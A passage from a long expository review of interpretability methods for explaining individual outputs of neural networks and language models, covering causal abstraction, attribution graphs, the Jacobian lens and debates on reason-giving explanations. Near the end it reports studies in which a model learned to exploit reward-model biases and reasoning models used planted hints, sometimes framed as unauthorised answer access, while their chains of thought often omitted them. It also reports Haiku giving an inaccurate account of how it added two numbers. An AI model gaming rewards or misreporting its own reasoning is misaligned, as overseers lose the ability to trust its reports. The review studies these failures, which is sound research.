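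To test whether the model depended on this variable, the researchers removed the two dimensions that contained it. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions had almost no effect. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so removing a variable the model needed for carrying should have caused far more mistakes. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama might also still have a carry variable in a non-linear form.

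This is a serious problem for explanations of single outputs. The experiment shows only that changing the variable can change the answer, but a person who saw the swap succeed would naturally conclude that the model answered 91 because this variable recorded a carry. The researchers suggest checking whether the pattern that separates the inputs is also the one that moves the output. The two patterns were at right angles in both parasite features, but not for the real grammatical rule about singular and plural subjects.

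### Predictions about new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and set a higher standard for explanations. They think an algorithm explains a system well if it helps people predict the system's behavior in cases they have not seen. Suppose we use the comparison circuit to explain how a child compares pairs of shapes and faces. We should then expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the two directions apart. If she fails, the variable B2 did not represent sameness in general.

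Testing a mapping on new cases exposes some of the misleading ones. In the experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues also used one set of names to find the mapping and a completely different set to test it. The interchange accuracy was then low, apparently because the mapping had captured facts about particular names rather than how the model represents givers and receivers.

An account that is exact for one range of inputs can be wrong outside it. The thirteen-variable network is correct for all inputs of 0 and 1. But suppose the inputs can be any numbers, and the shapes differ by 1 while the expressions differ by 0.001. Both pairs differ, so the answer should be "alike". The network gives Y = 0.999 − 0.99099, or about 0.008, so its output is "not alike". This error occurs whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic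 Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a model whose two inputs are always equal. A simpler model of it is right for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but wrong for (1, 0). The post concludes that a model that is right only on the narrow range should not count as a valid abstraction, because people want to understand how the algorithm works and use that knowledge for prediction.

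A test on new inputs is more demanding the more they differ from the original ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues scored their parasite features on examples they had kept out of the search, and the swaps still worked. Testing on new sentences of the same type does not show whether the system normally uses a variable. Finding that out requires removing the variable or comparing the patterns involved, as these researchers did.

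### Simplicity and accuracy

If a more complex mapping always gives a better score, someone must decide how much complexity to accept for a better score. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide. They noticed that the scores of linear mappings rose roughly with a language model's ability at the task, while the scores of complex mappings were high throughout. This inclined them to trust the linear mappings, but they say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

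Researchers had the same argument some years earlier about probes, which are small programs that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal state. A powerful probe might work out the information for itself. Some researchers compared a probe with one trained on meaningless labels, some reported accuracy and complexity together, and some measured the length of the shortest description of both the probe and its mistakes. None of these proposals settled the argument, but each would reveal an overly elaborate mapping. A reader who sees that a three-variable account needs an eight-layer network to connect it to the model can tell that the account is not really simple.

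An explanation can also use a simpler algorithm or a more accurate one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the comparison circuit except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A second algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. Under the simple algorithm, the network gives a wrong answer because it misrepresents the pair, whereas under the exact one it is correctly following a strange rule. The lender that accidentally refuses incomes of exactly £47,000 presents the same choice. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation if it usually predicts more, or if some larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

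Preferring the simplest account can still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor a small number of nodes singled out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm. They discuss accepting several accounts if each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

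Differences between interpretations of the same network are sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so a network must have more than one. At one extreme, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is true but not useful.

Two accounts at the same level may contradict each other about what the network did. Suppose two simple models predict the bank's decisions equally well and have passed the same interchange tests, but the applicant's arrears contributed to her refusal in only one of them. Either model may be good enough to predict whom the bank will refuse next, but to find out why it refused her, the engineer has to look for an intervention for which the models predict different results.

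## Tracing one output through a language model

The interchange test needs a candidate algorithm, and nobody has a list of likely ones for everything a large language model writes. Researchers can find candidate steps by examining a single run on one prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with estimates of their effects on each other and on the output.

Researchers at Anthropic set out the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build and check the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

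One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same word, so the output alone is not enough to tell which happened.

### Replacing neurons with features

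A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a group of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position. Neurons are what earlier sections called nodes. Here too, a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A list of the neurons that contributed to the output "Austin" would therefore help a reader as little as node 64879508 helped the job applicant.

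The first step is to train a second network to imitate the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. These units are the features, and researchers often call the whole set a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues use a type of network called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

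imitation error + λ × penalty for active features

The imitation error is the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' actual output, summed over the layers. The penalty grows as more features become active, so training leaves most of them at zero on any one token. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely. Some features respond to a particular word, and others make the model more likely to output one. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

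The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder for that model, the modified version and the original had the same most likely next word on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time cannot explain the original by itself.

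### From features to a graph

The researchers therefore correct the imitation separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position takes from the others. The corrected version matches the model's output on this prompt exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed.

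With all of this fixed, the direct effect of one feature, s, on another, t, is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", while a "capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Multiplying activity by weight gives effects of 2 and 0.6. If an error node adds 0.4, the "Austin" feature's total input is 3, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Each arrow in the graph represents one effect, and the effects on a feature always add up to its total input.

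Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. A program converts the arrows into each node into shares (here 67%, 20% and 13%), ignoring whether an effect is positive or negative. If A is the table of all these shares, then A² gives the strength of every two-arrow path, A³ does the same for three arrows, and the sum

B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of every node on every other by all routes. The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and, by default, keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

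A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group the nodes by hand. In one test, the 18-layer model was given the name of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its abbreviation, N, and it added "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" with different capitalisation or in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

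### Explaining "Austin", "rabbit" and "chocolate"

After grouping, the graph for the Dallas prompt has one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Labels with "say" stand for features that promote a word or a kind of word. Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the graph contains a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

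The graph describes the corrected imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Haiku itself. They chose the groups and labels before measuring effects. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

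They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. In the original run, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not U.S. states needed a stronger activation to change the answer.

These results are good evidence that Haiku said "Austin" partly because it had identified the state as Texas. They do not show how much of the original answer came from identifying Texas and how much came from the shortcut. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and strong enough activation could override a shortcut that had contributed a lot.

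The cause of a word can also lie several words earlier. Haiku was asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit", so the planned word had also affected the words before it. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

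Changing a feature that contributes only weakly to an output can still change the output. Lindsey and colleagues examined another model, which had learned in an experiment to satisfy the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One of these was a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features that represented the biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, contributed more, which suggests that training had led the model to mention chocolate whenever recipes came up. Yet reversing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so an explanation that listed only the strongest contributions would have left out features that affected the answer.

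### What the interventions can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they set them to a negative multiple of their original activity instead. They suspect this is necessary because each experiment captures only part of the mechanism. The but-for test, however, concerns what would have happened without a cause, and a reversed feature gives the model the opposite signal. The soup experiment therefore shows that the bias features could change the answer, but not that the model would have said something else if they had merely been inactive.

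Some confirmations are also nearly automatic. With attention fixed, inhibiting a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. Testing whether the effect continues to later features and to the output is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try an intervention over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

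They also tested the graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature in the graph and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs had put the effects in the right order. In another check, they disturbed the 18-layer model and its corrected imitation in the same way. One layer later, the directions in which the two had changed had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew significantly over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a short chain of effects than for a long one.

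The cross-layer design can also hide steps. The researchers gave the model an analogy to complete, in which Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to a missing word. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the method showed a path through a series of Copenhagen features, and it showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer and no longer showed the reinforcement. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 arrows with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones, so the number of steps in an explanation depends partly on the tool.

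### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement rather than a measurement, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that they published only successful examples, and that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The measurements also show large gaps. The largest transcoders had normalised imitation errors of 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt.

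The method takes attention patterns as given, but in many cases they are the interesting part of the process. When asked in what year World War II ended, with three options, Haiku correctly chose "(B)", the label for 1945. The graph traced this to a feature that was active just after "(B)" in the question, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that information affected the output through attention. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct answers and that play a crucial role, but are unsure how the rest works. A lender that asked a language model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" could easily run into the same problem.

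Error nodes can make up most of a graph when the prompt is unlike the text the transcoder was trained on. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for software to find passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, though an output can depend on a feature having stayed inactive. Haiku has features that promote saying it cannot answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. This is partly why it answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead of declining. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, points out that, more generally, a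 graph can account for what a model did but does not show what kept the model from doing something else. If Buijsman is right that an explanation always compares an outcome with a particular alternative, the person using a graph has to choose the alternative and, in practice, find a second prompt that produces it.

### Choosing the size of the pieces

Anyone who makes an attribution graph sets its level of detail through several choices, including the number of features, the penalty for active features, the pruning threshold and the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt at four pruning thresholds. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

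| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes loses little, and each later cut loses more per node, but these figures show no natural place to stop. The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

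The features have no natural level of detail either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting. A smaller dictionary would have more general features but would capture less of what the model computes.

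In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature is active in place of a general one that should also apply. For example, a dictionary might contain a feature for U.S. cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Someone reading the graph for a prompt about Los Angeles might then wrongly conclude that the fact that it is a U.S. city played no part in the output.

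Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that feature dictionaries do not provide canonical units, meaning a single correct set of pieces for explaining a model. Other researchers have proposed nested Matryoshka dictionaries so that general and specific features can coexist. Ameisen and colleagues think some kind of hierarchy is probably necessary because people are interested in different levels at different times. Whether nesting improves attribution graphs was still an open question when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review.

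Proportionality helps explain why no fixed set of groups would be right for every prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only its connection with Texas matters to the answer "Austin", so it makes sense to group this feature with other Texas features. In a prompt about Texan courts, the legal part might matter too, and then the same group would be too coarse. Yablo's condition concerns what a particular effect depended on, so it can justify different groups for different outputs.

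Researchers must also choose how to label features. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features even for simple addition, where they could check each feature on every sum. One feature was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but they had labelled it as a feature for any sum that ends in 5 because of the text that tended to follow. Researchers face a similar choice with networks that process images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes neurons with combinations of concepts, such as "cat and white, or dog". The user supplies the list of concepts, so someone who lists "animal" but not "cat" will get coarser descriptions of the same neurons.

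### Heads, neurons and weights

Features belong to a replacement network trained to imitate the model, so some researchers prefer to use units in the model itself. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) traces behaviour to attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, and can distinguish what one head does at different positions in the text. This approach needs no replacement network and includes attention. But researchers can know that a head mattered without knowing what it contributed, and Ameisen and colleagues object that large components have many unrelated roles in different texts.

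Individual neurons are smaller but have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with the most strongly active neurons, which are the easiest to interpret, and the features scored better on every measure. The researchers still expected graphs made of neurons to be useful, and others have since made some.

Researchers can also try to divide the weights into parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. A feature is a pattern of activity during a run, whereas the weights stay the same across runs, so dividing the weights should reveal more about the stored program and less about any single run. Ameisen and colleagues mention initial success with such methods, but only in small-scale settings.

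The researchers also tried to map how features affect each other in general, using only the weights between them. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, partly because they linked features that are never active together and so never affect an output. The map became much clearer when they included only features active in two-digit addition. An explanation of one output avoids this difficulty because it includes only features that were active at the time.

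### Repeating the Dallas result

In May 2025, Anthropic released free tools for making the graphs. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took. Researchers then gave a similar prompt about Dallas to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. As in Haiku, "Texas" features became active before "say Austin" features, and a shortcut operated alongside them.

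EleutherAI and Goodfire, two research organisations outside Anthropic, wrote their own versions of the method. Goodfire used its version to study how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some of the features it found made sense, such as one that suppresses numbers below 11 when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Anthropic staff co-wrote the review that reports these results, so it is not fully independent. However, separately written code gave broadly similar results, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the original findings.

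*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, another Google model, which takes images as well as text. Human experts still have to work out the final circuit.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried to automate the grouping, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. They had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups, for about five cents per small graph. They instructed it to choose the right level of detail based on the prompt. For the Dallas question, it might group the neighbouring southern states together but keep Texas separate.

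They then gave Gemma-2-2B 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a U.S. state as the middle step and half with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the program had not grouped them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features. Suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. The two-step pattern is therefore not limited to the Dallas question, although they tested only one small model on a simple type of question.

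Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs. A language model received a description of a group and had to pick the feature that belonged to it from ten candidates. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% of the time with automatic groups of roughly similar size. In a second test, with passages of text, the two kinds of group did about equally well. These tests show that the automatic groups are coherent, but a coherent group can still be the wrong one for explaining an output. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found.

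### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method from Anthropic looks for words instead of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. For each layer, the researchers measure how small changes in the model's internal state affect its final state at the same position and later ones, and they average the results over 1,000 prompts. They can then turn the state at any point into a list of words:

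word scores = U(J × h)

Here, h is the state at one layer and position, J is the averaged table of effects, and U is the model's own last step, which turns a final state into a score for each token. The words at the top of the list are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply". It only counted, but the lens also found "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers report that when they suppress representations of this kind, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control.

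A list of familiar words is much easier to understand than a graph with hundreds of nodes. But the model's vocabulary determines the list's level of detail, because the basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. The lens's results are also mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers.

Because the lens averages over many contexts, it shows what a state tends to make the model say, which is closer to "smoking causes lung cancer" than to a claim about one patient. The researchers average deliberately, since a table from a single prompt would mix the general tendency to say a word with the way the model was using the concept in that prompt. If "Texas" appears on the list before the model answers "Austin", there is reason to suspect that Texas played a part. To confirm it, someone would still have to intervene, for example by swapping the amounts of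 "Texas" and "California" in the state and leaving everything else unchanged.

### One sum or all sums

An attribution graph describes one run, and the algorithm behind the run may look quite different. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route in the graph estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself, so the researchers warn against reading much into the match.

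Other researchers have studied many sums at once and found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show what looks like a table of separate cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders can break up shapes like the helix, because their training encourages them to preserve information but not geometry. They call the graphs "execution traces", and a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

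Two papers that Lindsey and Ameisen both helped write differ on whether to keep aiming for the complete algorithm. In the earlier one, Ameisen and colleagues describe the ideal as a description whose units and connections are understandable and valid for every input, and they say that their graphs fall short of it. The later review sets a more modest goal. It compares the study of AI models to biology, where molecular biology and ecology describe life at different levels and are useful for different things. It predicts a mix of methods, and notes that much of what people know about language models comes from observing their behaviour. It also argues that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and it leaves open which practical uses need very precise explanations.

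The modest aim seems reasonable for most questions about a single output. A person can know why Haiku said "Austin" without knowing how it stores every capital. But an incomplete account is much better evidence that something contributed than that something did not. If a bank's language model refuses a loan and the graph contains no feature for the applicant's foreign-sounding name, the name may still have affected the output through the error nodes or the attention patterns. Changing the name in the prompt and running the model again would be a better first test.

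## Explanations by reasons and the model's own account

A bank whose language model has refused a loan could also ask the model why. The model would probably answer as a person would, with a few sentences about what it considered and what it was trying to achieve. Anyone can understand such an answer, unlike an attribution graph. But it is useful only if the applicant needs reasons of this kind and the reasons the model gives contributed to the refusal.

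### One standard for people and programs

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should cite beliefs and aims, as people's explanations of their own decisions do. They see a double standard in demanding a program's inner workings, since nobody asks judges to explain their decisions by describing their neurons. They find this demand in several official documents, including a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee suggested delaying some uses of neural networks until the networks could produce thorough explanations.

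Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one uses knowledge of what the parts are for, as a mechanic does. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can narrow its next move down to a few good ones without knowing anything about its program. One need not decide whether the computer really has beliefs, as long as treating it as if it did gives good predictions.

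Zerilli and colleagues also think that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and later give some other reason. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. Publicity about a case affects judges much as it affects jurors, although nearly all of them try to be impartial. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

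In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) says that an explanation by reasons must have the structure of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, and must allow people to keep track of how the system behaves. He argues that these two features are often enough for judging whether a decision is justified. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, and it doesn't always have to follow the steps the system took to compute its output. He thinks a list of every operation wouldn't explain how a neural network reached a conclusion, and that the same is true of humans.

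This is a much weaker requirement than causal abstraction. If two programs make identical decisions in different ways, the same beliefs and desires track both equally well. An explanation of this kind is enough for an applicant who wants to know whether the bank's policy is reasonable, but not for one who wants to know whether a clerical error contributed to her refusal.

### When reasons are not enough

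Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, people are mistaken to want AI systems to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second, which does seem weaker. If a bank's loan officers cannot explain why they refuse people, and its program's refusals are just as opaque, applicants have a reason to complain about both.

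The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Vaassen cites on this point, go further and defend a double standard in some cases. One of their examples is the 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a wrong signal about the plane's angle, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system believed the plane was climbing and decided to correct this, which was sensible given the belief. But this explanation leaves out why a single faulty sensor could produce the belief, which is what engineers need to know to prevent another crash.

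People sometimes need this kind of explanation for human behaviour too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities, we explain the shouting by the disorder rather than by a wish to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept this, but point out that engineers can often inspect and change a program's design, while nobody can yet do this with a brain. They conclude that we can ask more of programs, and that designers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for another person's mind. Zerilli and colleagues already agree that decisions should be as transparent as possible at reasonable cost, so the disagreement is partly about how much transparency is possible and what it costs.

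Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have nothing we could call a reason. A network that recognises dogs might rely on the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by two further terms. No ordinary belief about dogs matches this quantity. This is a good objection to expecting reasons from every system, but it doesn't show that a description of the design would serve people better. Such a description didn't help the job applicant who learned about node 64879508.

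Vaassen uses an example of human decision-making to object to relying on reasons. A hiring committee has an unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names. No member believes that candidates with such names are worse or wants to exclude them, so the bias isn't among the committee's beliefs and aims. Yet the committee systematically marks these candidates down, and this dependency may be more robust than anything its members could report. The members could give honest reasons for every decision and still leave out the cause that a candidate would most want to know about.

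This supports Zerilli and colleagues' claim that people are opaque, but it is also evidence against accepting stated reasons from people or programs as sufficient. Vaassen avoids the double standard because his concern for people who want to plan their lives applies equally to decisions made by committees and by programs.

### Causes and justifications

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "why". In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that someone who asks why a bank's program rejected her wants a justification as well as the causes, because she suspects that the program may have used the wrong criteria. He therefore prefers a definition by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. Zerilli likewise restricts his argument to explanations meant to justify a decision.

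A justification can be sound even if it has nothing to do with what caused the decision. Suppose a man has debts he could never repay, but the bank's program refuses him a loan because someone mistyped his postcode. His debts justify the refusal even though they played no part in it. If the bank checks only whether it can defend each decision, it will never find the error, and the program may then refuse the next applicant for the same reason, even if she could easily have repaid the loan. Conversely, an applicant who knows the program refused her because her income was below £30,000 may still ask whether £30,000 is a sensible limit.

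Müller distinguishes three grades of opacity. Opacity is shallow if the person affected doesn't know why a system produced its output but the institution using the system knows or could find out. It is standard if the experts don't know either, as with many neural networks. It is deep if nobody could know, even with perfect expertise. His examples of deep opacity concern privacy. For instance, nobody can guarantee that a set of medical records is anonymous, because someone may later invent a new method of analysis or combine the records with other data.

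Deep opacity in this sense concerns possible future uses of data, so it does not prevent anyone from explaining an output a system has already produced. For a refused loan, the useful distinction is between shallow opacity, where the bank knows the reason and only has to tell the applicant, and standard opacity, where nobody knows the reason and the bank needs research of the kind described in earlier sections.

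Müller adds that nobody currently expects an AI system to explain its own reasoning, since this would require more moral autonomy than people attribute to such systems. He says people instead want those who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. Language models nevertheless produce explanations of their own answers whenever asked, and most of these sound reasonable.

### A model's account of its own workings

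Haiku's addition is the best-known case in which such an explanation was wrong. The attribution graph for 36 plus 59 showed separate routes for estimating the sum and finding its last digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition by predicting answers. Nothing in this training would have made the model's description match the way it adds.

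Haiku's reply fully justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95 and can see that it is right. But as a causal account, the reply conflicts with the graph. A person who checked only whether the explanation led to the answer would not notice this conflict.

Models' reports can depend on what is happening inside them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's internal state during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Because he had added the pattern himself, he knew what a correct report would be. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it very rarely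 claimed to notice an injected thought when he had added nothing.

Guessing could hardly produce this result, so the reports must sometimes depend on the state they describe. But the model missed the concept about four times in five, even under conditions chosen to make it noticeable. So if a model explains a refusal without mentioning the applicant's name, the omission is no better evidence that the name played no part than a gap in an attribution graph would be.

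### Hints planted in the question

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text is a better candidate for explaining the answer than a description written afterwards, because it is part of the input for the answer and so can help cause it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its written steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used.

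Researchers had doubts about models' explanations of their own answers before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether these explanations omit things that affected the answer. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They found that how much the answer changed varied greatly from task to task.

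In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they took the hint to be a cause of the switch and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. In another test, models rewarded during training for using such hints learned to use them more, but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

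Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the main experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights. He used 498 questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. For each question, he chose one wrong answer at random and wrote several hints that pointed to it. For example, one hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured this answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, which made 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these, the model switched to the hinted answer after a hint given in words.

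Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each chain of thought and judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three language models then judged the remaining cases.

| Source of the answer, according to the hint | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
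|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier choice | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

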